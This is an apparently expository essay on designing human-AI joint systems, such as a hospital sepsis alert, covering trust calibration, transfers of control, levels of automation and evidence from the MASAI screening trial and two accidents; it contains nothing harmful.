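Even an excellent display is of little use if it appears at the wrong moment. With the *Joint Control Framework*, designers draw a timeline of an episode and mark which person or machine senses, decides and acts. They also mark how abstractly each one works, on six levels: the status of equipment and actions (1), practical constraints (2), plans (3), trade-offs (4), goals (5) and the kind of situation they are in (6). A warning on the ward might run as follows, with invented times.

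| Minute | Who | What happens | Activity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software | Detects a rise in pulse and temperature | Senses | 1, status |
| 1 | Software | Suggests a blood test and antibiotics | Proposes | 3, plan |
| 9 | Nurse | Examines the patient and concludes that he probably has an infection | Senses, decides | 6, situation |
| 20–30 | Doctor | Weighs early treatment against a possible allergy, then orders the drug | Decides | 4, trade-offs |
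| 30–50 | Nurse | Prepares and gives the drug | Acts | 1, action |

A weakness in this design is that the software gives the nurse a plan in minute 1, when she first needs to know what kind of situation this is, and the plan doesn't help her with that. Mussi and colleagues suggest that someone who receives a plan may also need an explanation of its goals, its trade-offs and the constraints on carrying it out. The software could add to its warning that the patient had surgery two days ago and that the laboratory cannot test his blood before seven.

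A timeline also shows how long the partners can wait. Power grid operators use a *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose the hospital wants the patient to have antibiotics within 60 minutes of the warning. Preparing and giving them takes 20 minutes, so the doctor has to decide by minute 40. If she needs ten minutes to reach the ward and ten more to examine him, someone has to call her by minute 20. If the software waited half an hour for the nurse's reply before contacting the doctor, the hospital would miss its target even if everyone then worked perfectly.

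*Coactive design*, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2011 for people working with robots, starts from how the partners depend on each other. Designers divide the work into small tasks and ask who can do each one and who could help. Help may be necessary, because a partner cannot do the task alone, or optional, because it makes the result quicker or more reliable. An ordinary list of who does what would leave out the optional help. The designers then ask whether the partners can observe each other's state, predict each other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct each other, and they make any missing ability a requirement for the design.

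| Task | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software watches the patient's readings | The nurse can see that a sensor has come loose | She knows how soon a warning will follow a change | She can record that a fast pulse is normal for this patient |
| The nurse examines the patient | The software registers that she is at the bedside | It has an expected time for her findings | It can remind her of a missing temperature reading |
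| The doctor decides on antibiotics | The nurse can see that the doctor has opened the case | She knows when to expect an answer | She can pass the case to another doctor |

In the table, the software can prompt the nurse as well as take instructions from her. The second row also has a drawback for her, because the hospital would have to track where she is. The last row involves no software, but the delay that harms the patient could easily arise there.

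None of these methods guarantees the nurse a sensible job. She might be able to observe, predict and direct the software in every task and still spend the night confirming its readings. Mussi and colleagues therefore want designers to check that the tasks people keep form a meaningful role, and that people can see the results of their decisions. They complain that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring. The aim of giving people a meaningful role is a reason to leave some tasks with them even where a machine could do the work. Neither the leftover principle nor the compensatory principle provides such a reason.

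### Hou's system, module by module

Hou's framework is for systems that change while they run, whereas the methods above could all produce a system that stays the same after launch. DRDC, the Canadian defence research agency where he works, explored the approach in a three-year project on workstations for controlling several drones from a maritime patrol aircraft. Software agents could change the display or the controls as the mission and the operator's state changed. Hou's *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* names five modules for such a system: situation assessment, operator state monitoring, an adaptation engine, an adaptive interface and adaptive automation.

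An example shows what each one does. At 3:10 a.m., a patient's pulse rises from 85 to 115 and his temperature rises to 38.4°C while his nurse is preparing drugs for someone else.

The *situation assessment* module compares events with the plan. It contains the patient's earlier readings, the schedule (his next routine check is at six) and the state of the surroundings (the laboratory is closed and the sensor is working). From these it infers that he may have an infection and that someone should examine him within half an hour.

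Meanwhile, *operator state monitoring* assesses the nurse, which could include her workload, fatigue, attention, situation awareness, motivation and strong negative emotions. Hou's military version also uses bodily signals, but a hospital would probably have to rely on behaviour alone. The module might infer that she is overloaded if she is ten hours into her shift, has four unfinished tasks and has taken longer than usual to answer her last three messages.

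Neither inference is enough to act on alone, because a problem arises only when a patient needs urgent care and the nurse is busy. The *adaptation engine* compares the two inferences, finds that the situation demands more than the nurse can currently give, and selects a response. Feigh and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which a system perceives, selects and acts. They compare a good adaptive system to a skilled assistant who watches quietly and helps without being asked.

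The system can respond by changing what the nurse sees or hears, through the *adaptive interface*, or who does the work, through the *adaptive automation*. The interface might hold back two routine messages and put the warning at the top of her screen, with the readings that have changed. The automation might draft the blood-test request and assign the examination to a free nurse on the next ward. If nobody has opened the warning after five minutes, the cycle begins again.

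The difference between the two responses matters for safety. The nurse's job stays the same if the interface moves a message, but if the automation reassigns the examination, she has to know, or both nurses may go to the patient, or neither. A good design would therefore show her every transfer, even though this gives her one more message to read.

This design also depends on the system's inferences being correct. If its assessment of the situation, its assessment of the nurse and its choice of response are each right 90% of the time, independently, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. The nurse's slow replies, for example, might mean that she is overloaded, or that she is already at this patient's bedside with her phone in her pocket. In the second case, reassigning the examination would waste another nurse's time.

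Designers must make many decisions before the software runs. In Hou's roadmap, they first analyse the field of work. They then choose a design framework, analytical techniques, a design method and a way to monitor the operator, and finally ensure that the design complies with the field's standards. The 2014 book by Hou and his co-authors includes separate steps for deciding who has authority, how far the system may adapt and what should trigger a change. For example, a hospital could decide that the software may reassign an examination but never cancel one.

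The picture is harder to keep accurate if the software keeps learning. Puscas describes co-adaptive guidance, in which designers allow for the user's understanding of the system, the situation and the system's own model all changing together. The model of the user can then serve as a safeguard. If a different operator suddenly takes over, the system might detect that the signals no longer match the model and stop. Stopping would be a nuisance on a ward that changes staff three times a day, but the system could simply load the new nurse's record at each shift change.

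### Seven properties of a machine that people can trust

Hou's architecture lets the machine influence what the nurse attends to, and even what work she does, so her trust in it matters. He and his colleagues start from the idea that trust between people depends on both capability and integrity. Machines are already capable in some areas, and the seven IMPACTS properties describe what would serve as a machine's substitute for integrity.

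| Property | What it requires of the machine | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Its goals match those of its users and their ethical norms | It aims to find infections, not to raise the number of warnings that staff accept |
| Measurability | People can observe and measure its behaviour and look for patterns | It keeps a record of each warning and of what the patient turned out to have |
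| Performance | It works reliably and predictably | The same readings produce the same warning |
| Adaptivity | It adjusts to changes in the situation, the task and the user's state, and spares her time and attention | It holds back routine messages during an emergency |
| Communication | It and its users exchange intentions, actions and reasons in both directions | The nurse can record why she dismissed a warning |
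| Transparency | It explains itself at a suitable moment and in suitable detail | It shows the main readings at once and the rest on request |
| Security | It stays safe in accidents and under attack | If the network fails, every screen shows that the alert has stopped |

Hou writes that integrity requires an AI system to act with "strength of character". It is hard to say what that would mean for software, and the list is more useful as a set of checkable requirements. Some are easy to check. For example, an engineer can feed the same readings in twice and compare the warnings. Others require judging the organisation, because the software's "intention" is whatever goal the supplier and the hospital gave it.

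The properties can also conflict. Under *adaptivity*, the alert should treat a tired nurse differently from a rested one, but she may then find it less predictable, which counts against *performance*. If she learns that it holds back messages when she is busy, silence could mean either that nothing is wrong or that a message is being held. *Transparency* could help, for instance through a small count of held messages, but the team still has to choose how much predictability to give up.

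IMPACTS guided the design of a decision aid that shows which of the steps required before a weapon is released are complete. Hou says that a large military exercise validated the properties, but the published evidence is mainly favourable opinions from the experts who took part.

### Comparing trust with what the machine deserves

A machine could have most of these properties and still receive too much trust or too little. Hou's answer is a trust-management system that runs alongside the five modules and tries to hold the operator's trust near the right level, roughly as a thermostat holds a temperature. It works in five steps:

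1. Before the work begins, it estimates how inclined the operator is to trust machines in general.
2. During the work, it adjusts this estimate for the current situation and for any difference between what the operator expected the machine to do and what it did. The result is the operator's trust.
3. It also estimates how much trust the machine deserves. It starts from how trustworthy the machine appears to the operator and corrects this with the machine's assessment of its own condition.
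4. It compares the two. If the difference crosses a threshold in either direction, it requests a repair.
5. The adaptation engine works out from the other modules why the mismatch arose, and selects a remedy.

The system requests a repair when |*T* − *D*| > *k*, where *T* is the operator's trust, *D* is the trust the machine deserves and *k* is the largest acceptable gap between them. Hou allows separate upper and lower thresholds, but this formula uses one for simplicity.

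Hou's example is a robot that arrives late because it lost its satellite signal and had to navigate by a slower method. Suppose, on a scale of 0 to 100, that the operator's trust has fallen to 40 although the robot still deserves 70, and that *k* is 15. The gap is 30 points, so the system requests a repair. The robot's interface displays an apology, explains the lost signal, and offers to warn the operator sooner if the arrival time slips again. It also suggests that the operator steer the robot by hand until the signal returns. Hou excludes repairs that blame somebody else or deny the fault, because he considers them unethical.

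The example deals with trust that has fallen too low, but the same comparison applies when trust is too high. A nurse's trust in the sepsis alert might be 80 on the children's ward, where the alert might deserve only 50. The gap is the same size, but the remedy would have to lower her trust, perhaps with a notice that nobody has tested the alert on children. A supplier might be less willing to build this remedy than the apology.

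Step 3 seems to be the weakest part of the design. If a machine has an undetected fault, its self-assessment will be too high, and the loop will move the operator's trust in the wrong direction. Suppose a loose sensor means that the alert deserves a trust of 40, but the machine's self-assessment raises *D* to 85. A nurse who has noticed some odd readings has sensibly lowered her trust to 45. The system then calculates a gap of 40 points and acts to raise her trust in a faulty machine. To avoid this, *D* would have to depend on outside evidence, such as how many recent warnings the laboratory confirmed.

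*T* is also difficult to measure. People can report their trust on a questionnaire, but a nurse cannot fill one in after every warning, so the software has to infer her trust from her behaviour. If she dismisses a warning within two seconds, she may distrust it or may already know what is wrong with the patient. Hou acknowledges that the sensitivity of trust measures limits the system, and he leaves building and testing a prototype to future work.

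Puscas's longer-term aim is for people and machines to trust each other. He explains that a machine's "trust" in a person is, in practice, a mechanism that checks whether her inputs are consistent and unaffected by stress. The sepsis software might require a nurse to confirm her choice if she dismissed ten warnings in ten seconds. This could prevent some mistakes, but it would also give the software a small power to delay her.

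### What the paradigm assumes about authority and error

Hou and his colleagues hold that a trusting relationship allows control to pass safely between person and machine. But a safe transfer also requires both sides to know that control has moved, and whoever receives it needs current information and enough time to use it. If a driver needs one second to notice an alarm, six to understand the road and two to steer, she needs nine seconds in total, and a car that gives her only five leaves her in charge before she can control it. The same car could hand over safely on an empty road with thirty seconds' notice. So designers have to check that control can move safely in each transfer.

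Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine than control. Software can take over the timing of a blood test, but it cannot answer to the family if the test comes too late. Hou and his colleagues write that responsibilities can pass to the machine, but somebody, such as the hospital or the supplier, would have to accept them on its behalf, and no module in the architecture arranges this.

Supporters of joint systems also differ on how far authority should shift between person and machine. Mussi and colleagues consider a person in the loop essential to prevent critical failures in the networks they study, but they call it an open question how far human oversight is feasible. Puscas describes *dynamic task allocation*, which reserves the riskiest and most morally important decisions for people and leaves the rest to machines. A designer can therefore treat the person and machine as one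 system without deciding which should have the final say when they disagree.

The paradigm also assumes that errors arise from mismatches between person and machine. On the ward, the nurse might believe that the software is monitoring a patient whose sensor somebody has muted. She might trust the software too much, or she might be trying to let a dying patient sleep while it keeps issuing prompts for blood tests. In each case, an investigator who examined the nurse and the software separately might find that both were doing their jobs correctly.

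Some errors do not fit this description. A sensor can break. A ward can have too few nurses to answer even perfect warnings, although a team that treats staffing as part of the system could count that as a mismatch too. If "mismatch" covers every case in which the parts failed to produce a good result, it no longer explains any of them. The term "design failure" carries a similar risk, because it can be stretched to cover every human mistake.

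A more serious problem is that the person and the machine can make the same mistake. An elderly patient with an infection may have no fever and an almost normal pulse, so the software raises no warning and the nurse sees nothing unusual. Both miss the infection, even though they have the same information, the same picture of the patient and well-calibrated trust in each other. A blood test might reveal the infection, but better communication between the nurse and the software would not.

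## Evidence for interaction-centred design and the ways it fails

To test whether interaction-centred design prevents errors, researchers would have to compare different ways of arranging work between the same people and the same software. Hou and his colleagues support their framework mainly with expert opinion and its adoption by official bodies. Stronger evidence comes from medical trials that do not use the interaction-centred label.

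### How Hou and his colleagues validated the framework

Hou and Wang (2022) write that large international military exercises validated the framework, the design approach and the IMPACTS trust properties. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) describe an evaluation of the weapon-release decision aid in one such exercise, where operators controlled several uncrewed vehicles. They concluded from the experts' positive feedback that the aid was effective and that IMPACTS was useful for designing it. Two of them worked for DRDC, the agency that developed the framework, and the third worked for the Royal Canadian Air Force, which supported the trials.

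Feedback of this kind can reveal that a screen is confusing or that a step takes too long, and approval from experienced operators is a good reason to keep developing the aid. But their approval is weak evidence that the aid prevents wrong decisions, because operators do not always know when they have made one. To test whether it does, researchers would have operators work through the same scenarios with and without the aid. If operators made a serious error in 4% of engagements without it and 2% with it, the researchers would need about 1,140 simulated engagements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To attribute any improvement to the seven IMPACTS properties, they would also need to compare the aid with a good one designed another way.

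The other main example is a computer tutor for Canadian soldiers learning to dispose of improvised bombs. Students question virtual witnesses, and the tutor adapts its instruction to their answers and performance. In his 2025 slides, Hou writes that the tutor made the course cheaper and more efficient, and gives its effectiveness as 94%. He doesn't say who evaluated it, how many students took part or what it was compared with. The figure could mean that 94% of students passed, that their average score was 94%, or that scores rose by 94%. Even if it is a pass rate, readers would need the pass rate from before the tutor was introduced to judge whether it helped.

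Branbury, Osgoode and colleagues (2010) describe earlier work on such a tutor in *Stakeholder Analysis for the CF Counter-IED Training Course*. DRDC had hired their employer, CAE Professional Services, to analyse the existing courses and inform the tutor's design and evaluation. This kind of analysis can show what students and instructors need, but not whether students later learned more.

Official bodies have also taken up the framework. Hou and his colleagues say it supplied guiding principles for two NATO documents on drones, one about sensing and avoiding other aircraft and the other about human-systems integration. Puscas discusses interaction-centred design in her report for the UN's disarmament research institute. This uptake suggests that other specialists find the ideas useful, but a committee can adopt guidance because it is clear and fits existing practice, even if nobody has measured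 its effect on accidents. Hou also co-chairs the human-factors committee of an international group on uncrewed aircraft, so some of the uptake may reflect his own work.

### A trial in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of dividing work between radiologists and software on a much larger scale. One group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software's estimate of each woman's risk determined how many radiologists read her mammogram. Two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest, so a person still read every image. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

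Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

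| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. But it includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI-supported reading reduced interval cancers.

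Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Standard screening takes two readings per woman, or 2,000 for every 1,000 women. A 44% reduction leaves about 1,120, so roughly 120 of every 1,000 women had a second reader.

The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 1.4 more per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, so finding those would be overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

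This is good evidence that one combination of software and workflow performs at least about as well as standard screening, with much less work. It is only indirect evidence for interaction-centred design, because one group had both new software and a new workflow and the other had neither. A trial could isolate the workflow's effect by giving both groups the same software and varying only the rule for sending images to a second reader.

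The software version also matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the Swedish trial sent mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 to two. The study compared the version used in the trial with a newer one on past cases. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under that rule, updating the software alone would have halved the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist, from 12.9% to 6.5%. The update would have made little difference to interval cancers, because both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of them.

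The 2026 trial of traffic-light signals for doctors comes closer to isolating the effect of the interaction, because both groups could consult the same model and differed only in what they saw about its reliability. Doctors who saw the signals scored better, which directly supports the claim that the same model can produce better or worse results depending on how people work with it. However, the trial involved no real patients.

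For a task as narrow as screening people with diabetes for eye damage, removing the need for interaction between people and AI may work as well as improving it. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes and no specialist checked its readings. The software detected 87.2% of the people with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance for US approval.

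### Two transfers of control that failed

Interaction-centred designers also assume that control can pass safely from one partner to another. The accidents involving Air France Flight 447 and the US destroyer *John S. McCain* show what can happen when the partners lack something a safe transfer requires, such as up-to-date information or shared knowledge of who has control. Neither system was designed under Hou's paradigm, so the accidents are evidence only about this assumption.

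On 1 June 2009, Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls took over at once and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

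The pilots knew they had control, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit did not clearly display this. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning then stopped because the measured airspeed had become so low that the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid. The warning could therefore stop after a wrong action and return after a correct one, as it did later when the pilot lowered the nose and the data became valid again.

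The BEA also found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A better display might have shown them sooner what had failed, but they would still have had to fly the aircraft in conditions they had never practised. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which the operator takes over only when something is already wrong.

The *John S. McCain* failed a different condition. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer was approaching the busy Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both the steering and the engines, so he ordered a sailor at the next station to take over the engines. The crew unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman's controls stopped responding and he reported that the ship had lost steering, although it still worked from the other station. The rudder moved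 to the centre and the ship began to turn left. The sailor at the other station then slowed one propeller before the other, which tightened the turn. About three minutes after the transfer, the destroyer collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the crew had been using a backup mode that let crew at one station take over the steering without agreement from those at the other. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made mistakes more likely. But it concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

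The ship's transfer of control was between two sailors, so it is only an analogy for a transfer between a person and an AI system, but the remedy would be similar. Designers could require the receiving station to accept control and the sending station to confirm that control has passed. A warship also needs a way to take control from a damaged station whose crew cannot confirm anything. It would therefore make sense to require confirmation for routine transfers, allow a station to seize control in an emergency, and always display at every station who is steering.

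### Why adaptive systems are harder to get right

The designers of the aircraft and the destroyer had set rules in advance for changing modes. Adaptive automation can also respond to the operator's condition, which is hard to sense and changes as soon as the software helps.

Suppose the ward software scores a nurse's workload from 0 to 100. It takes over her routine notes when the score is above 70 and returns them when it is below 70. When her score reaches 75, the software takes the notes, which lowers her score to 60. It then returns them, and her score goes back to 75. She could gain and lose the same task every few minutes. Designers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for returning the work, such as 50. But then the software would keep the notes while her score stayed at 60, and she might spend most of the shift without writing any.

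Watching people can also change how they behave. Greengrass warns that clinicians may withhold doubts and provisional judgements if they fear somebody will use the record to evaluate them. A nurse who knows the software treats slow replies as a sign of overload might reply before she has finished thinking, and the system would then record that she was coping well.

Adaptive behaviour is also hard to predict. The crew of Flight 447 could not make sense of even an alarm that followed a fixed rule. If the sepsis software adapts to each user, two nurses may get different warnings about the same patient, and neither can easily tell the other what to expect. The hospital could limit the software to three named settings and always display the current one. This would make the software easier to understand but lose some of the benefit of adapting to each nurse.

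Hou and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that the more a machine does, the worse the consequences when it fails. Other researchers have called this the lumberjack effect. A nurse whose software only sorts messages can quickly sort them herself if it crashes. If the software has also been assigning examinations for six hours, she first has to find out which patients nobody has seen.

Designers cannot test every situation that might arise in a system that combines people and AI. Suppose ten things affect the system's behaviour, such as a nurse's workload, the state of a sensor and the current setting, and each can take three values. They can combine in 59,049 ways. At one minute per test, checking them all would take 41 days. What happened just before also matters, and testing every combination followed by every other would take more than 6,600 years.

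Engineers usually deal with this by choosing tests that include every pair of values at least once, which here would take fewer than 20 tests. Such tests are good at finding faults caused by two conditions together, but the *John S. McCain* accident involved more than two. The steering was in its backup mode, the crew was separating the steering from the engines, the propellers were responding separately, and some of the sailors came from a ship with different controls.

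Showing that failures are rare takes far more tests than finding some of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than one transfer in 10,000 fails, the hospital has to observe about 30,000 representative transfers without a failure. It could do this after launch by recording every transfer, provided that early failures would do little harm.

Shared control also makes it harder to say who is responsible. In 2018 the destroyer's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and a year later the safety investigators traced the collision mainly to the Navy's inadequate oversight. Both findings can be right, because a court judges a person's conduct and investigators look for causes. On the ward, the software might reassign an examination from one nurse to a second who never opens the message. The first nurse would then think she had handed over the patient, while the second would not know he had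 been assigned to her. The hospital could prevent this by keeping the first nurse responsible until the second accepts, but then the system would give the first nurse less relief when she was busiest.

### Whether the paradigm is human-centred design under a new name

A human-centred designer could say that her method already includes all of this. Billings wanted pilots and automation to monitor each other as early as 1991, and ISO's standard recommends that teams study the setting and include everyone with a stake in the result. DRDC's contractor analysed stakeholders to inform the bomb-disposal tutor, much as the standard recommends. On this view, what Hou calls interaction-centred design is just good human-centred design, and he compares it with poor examples of the same method.

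Hou's supporters can reply that the label makes designers check things they might otherwise miss. A team could follow all six of ISO's principles without timing a handover or deciding what information the machine needs about its user. The Joint Control Framework and coactive design have the advantage of addressing these questions directly, but a human-centred team could use both methods without changing any of its principles. The objection therefore weakens Hou's claim that human-centred design can be harmful more than it weakens the case for the methods he recommends.

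Researchers could test the label by giving several teams of each kind the same brief and budget and comparing their designs. If the designs differed at least as much within each group as between the groups, the label would add little. In the meantime, buyers can specify the results they want, because a supplier could satisfy a request for "interaction-centred design" with a set of diagrams. For example, a hospital's contract could require that 19 out of 20 night nurses identify within ten seconds who is due to examine a patient next, and the hospital could then check whether the system meets that requirement.

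### The dispute over AI teammates

Shneiderman objects to treating computers as teammates because they cannot take responsibility as people do. He argues that designers who imitate human teamwork may neglect what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or displaying large amounts of information at once. Calling a computer a teammate could also lead users to expect it to understand more than it does.

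Hou and colleagues give some good examples of what worries him. They write that people's trust in highly capable machines should closely resemble their trust in one another. They describe software agents that can "think for themselves", and suggest that some autonomous systems have "possibly free will". A nurse who took this literally might expect the alert to tell her when it was unsure, as a good colleague would, even if nobody had designed it to do so.

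Advocates of teaming can answer that they are describing how the work fits together. Klein, Woods and their colleagues wanted partners to be able to predict and direct each other, and engineers can test for both without believing that a machine has intentions. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming also questions whether team members automatically share goals. It points out that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on broader information than they have and so appears to pursue a different goal. For example, software that monitors a whole hospital might send the only free doctor away from a nurse's ward to a patient in greater danger elsewhere. To the nurse, the software would seem to be neglecting her patient. The two could cooperate better if the hospital had told her how it sets priorities between wards and whom to call when she disagrees.

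The committee's report also draws on research showing that it can be sensible to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person. Suppose a nurse detects 95% of abnormal readings and the software detects 90%, but monitoring the readings takes an hour of her shift. If she could prevent more harm by spending that hour with her sickest patients, she should leave the monitoring to the software. Hou's trust-management system compares her trust in the machine with how trustworthy it is, but the system would also need to account for what else she could do with her time.

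It is unclear whether the word "teammate" itself causes misplaced trust. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, incorrect advice misled doctors about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that people can trust a machine too much without anyone calling it a teammate, but the experiment did not test the effect of the word. Researchers could do so by giving two groups the same software, calling it a teammate in one group and a tool in the other, and counting how often each group followed its errors. Until someone runs that experiment, suppliers could easily avoid the word in manuals and training while keeping every requirement that advocates of teaming have proposed.

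### A clinical proposal that researchers could test

Greengrass's 2026 proposal for AI in diagnosis is called Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement, or BRACE. During a case, the software shows uncertainty and keeps alternative diagnoses and unanswered questions in view. Over many cases, it is meant to leave clinicians enough of the reasoning to keep up their skills. The proposal also limits what the software may infer about a clinician, what it may change as a result, and who may use the record. Clinicians can report the AI's errors, but people review the reports before anyone changes the model.

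Greengrass wants to avoid what he calls design inversion, in which support meant to reduce a weakness makes it worse. One of his examples is software that summarises a patient's case when a shift ends. A night doctor might suspect pneumonia but note that one leg is swollen, and ask the next doctor to consider a blood clot if the patient's breathing gets worse. If the summary includes only "pneumonia", it saves the next doctor time but removes the doubt that might have led her to look for a clot and reach the right diagnosis.

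Greengrass's central hypothesis is that the amount and kind of thinking clinicians still do while using AI will predict how well they later perform without it. To test this, he proposes to measure that thinking during ordinary use, assess the same clinicians with the AI switched off, and follow them over time. Audits would check whether the software had begun to infer more about the clinicians than the rules allow. He would have to abandon or revise the hypothesis if clinicians who did more of the reasoning themselves performed no better without the AI.

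Following the same people removes lasting differences between them, such as talent. But a quieter month could still both give a doctor more time to think and leave her better rested for the assessment. A randomised trial would be stronger. One group could see the model's diagnosis immediately and the other only after working through the alternatives. Because both groups would use the same model, the trial would also test the interaction separately from the software.

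Such a trial would need to measure patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' skill, because the two aims can conflict. Suppose a ward's software detects 800 of 1,000 patients with sepsis. Making nurses think first raises the share of the other 200 whom they detect themselves from 70% to 80%, but delays treatment of the 800 by four minutes each. The nurses would find 20 more cases. Whether this justified the delay would depend on how much harm four minutes does to a patient with sepsis, which a test of the nurses' skill would not measure.

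## Who decides when person and machine disagree

A nurse who assesses a case independently will sometimes reach a different conclusion from the software, and the patient can get only one treatment. Hospitals usually give one person the final say, but this doesn't fully settle who decides, because authority consists of several powers that different people and machines can hold.

### The parts of authority

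Suppose the sepsis software can *propose* an order for antibiotics by drafting it. The doctor who signs the draft *decides*. A pharmacist who can refuse to release the drug because of an allergy has a *veto*. If the hospital lets the software send some orders without a signature, a senior nurse may be able to *take control back* by limiting it to drafts again. The committee that set these permissions can *change the rules*.

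A person can have one of these powers without the others. The pharmacist can stop a wrong drug but cannot order the right one. The senior nurse can prevent tomorrow's automatic orders, but the patient may already have received what was ordered tonight.

The power to change the rules is the easiest to overlook. Mussi and colleagues describe a highly automated way of running a railway in which the AI detects a problem, chooses a new timetable and puts it into effect. Supervisors don't decide individual cases, but they influence all of them by reviewing the AI's performance and adjusting its settings, such as which trains get priority and how long a delay must be before the AI reacts.

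### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank devised their ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table lists the levels in the form most later writers use, with a version of the sepsis software for each level.

| Level | What the machine does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The doctor works from the charts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every test and treatment that might apply |
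| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends antibiotics |
| 5 | Carries it out if the person approves | It sends the order when the doctor signs |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | It sends the order after ten minutes unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It sends the order and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks | She finds out if she opens the record |
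| 9 | Acts, and informs her only if it selects the case for her attention | She finds out if it rates the case as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | She has no part in it |

The doctor is in the loop up to level 5. At level 6 she is on the loop and can only veto the order, and from level 7 the system sends the order before she hears of it.

A machine can do a lot of one part of the work and none of another, and a single number can't show this. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages: sensing, analysis, decision and action. Each stage can have its own level. The sepsis software might collect every reading and calculate the risk without help, recommend a treatment at level 4, and leave the nurse to give the drug. The three thought designers could safely automate sensing and analysis further than the decision when a wrong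 choice would have serious consequences.

The stages also help to identify where a disagreement lies. If the nurse and the software differ on the patient's pulse, she can check the sensor, and her view should usually prevail. If they have the same twenty readings and differ only on how likely an infection is, the software's estimate may well be better. If they differ only on whether to wake a dying man for a blood test, the decision depends on what he would want, which his family and the staff can judge better than the software.

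Neither scheme covers coordination in much detail. The Patriot crews who had ten seconds to veto an engagement were at level 6, and so is a doctor who has ten minutes to cancel an order, though their situations have little in common. The levels also leave out whether anyone else knows what the machine is about to do. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they lead designers to focus on the computer rather than on its work with the operator.

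### Three rules for a disagreement

When person and machine disagree, technology-centred designers let the more reliable party decide. Human-centred designers insist that the person can always overrule the machine. Interaction-centred designers let the situation determine who decides, under rules that everyone has agreed on beforehand.

The reliability rule requires knowing whether the person or the machine is more reliable in the case at hand, but records usually contain only averages. Software that is right 98% of the time may be wrong nearly every time a sensor comes loose. The human-centred rule assumes that the person is conscious, informed and quick enough to use her power to decide.

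Power grid operators already use something like the interaction-centred rule among themselves. According to Mussi and colleagues, when several operators must handle an overloaded line, rules set in advance determine who leads, for instance by geographic area or by referring the decision to management. The operators therefore don't have to argue about who is in charge while the line heats up. But whoever writes such rules has to foresee the situation, and two organisations may write conflicting rules.

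Accident investigators have examined several cases in aviation in which these differences mattered.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

On a modern Airbus, the designers have the final say over how far the pilot can push the aircraft. Computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and, while working normally, do not let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up, or raise its nose so far that the wings stall. Boeing left the final decision to the pilot on its 777, where the controls get heavier near a limit but a pilot who applies enough force can go past it.

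Pilots who favour Boeing's approach can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered and landed the badly damaged aircraft after it had endured about five times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus would allow. Supporters of hard limits can reply that an Airbus would have prevented the steep roll that started the dive. Both arguments depend on what would have happened in an Airbus, and one accident cannot settle which design saves more lives.

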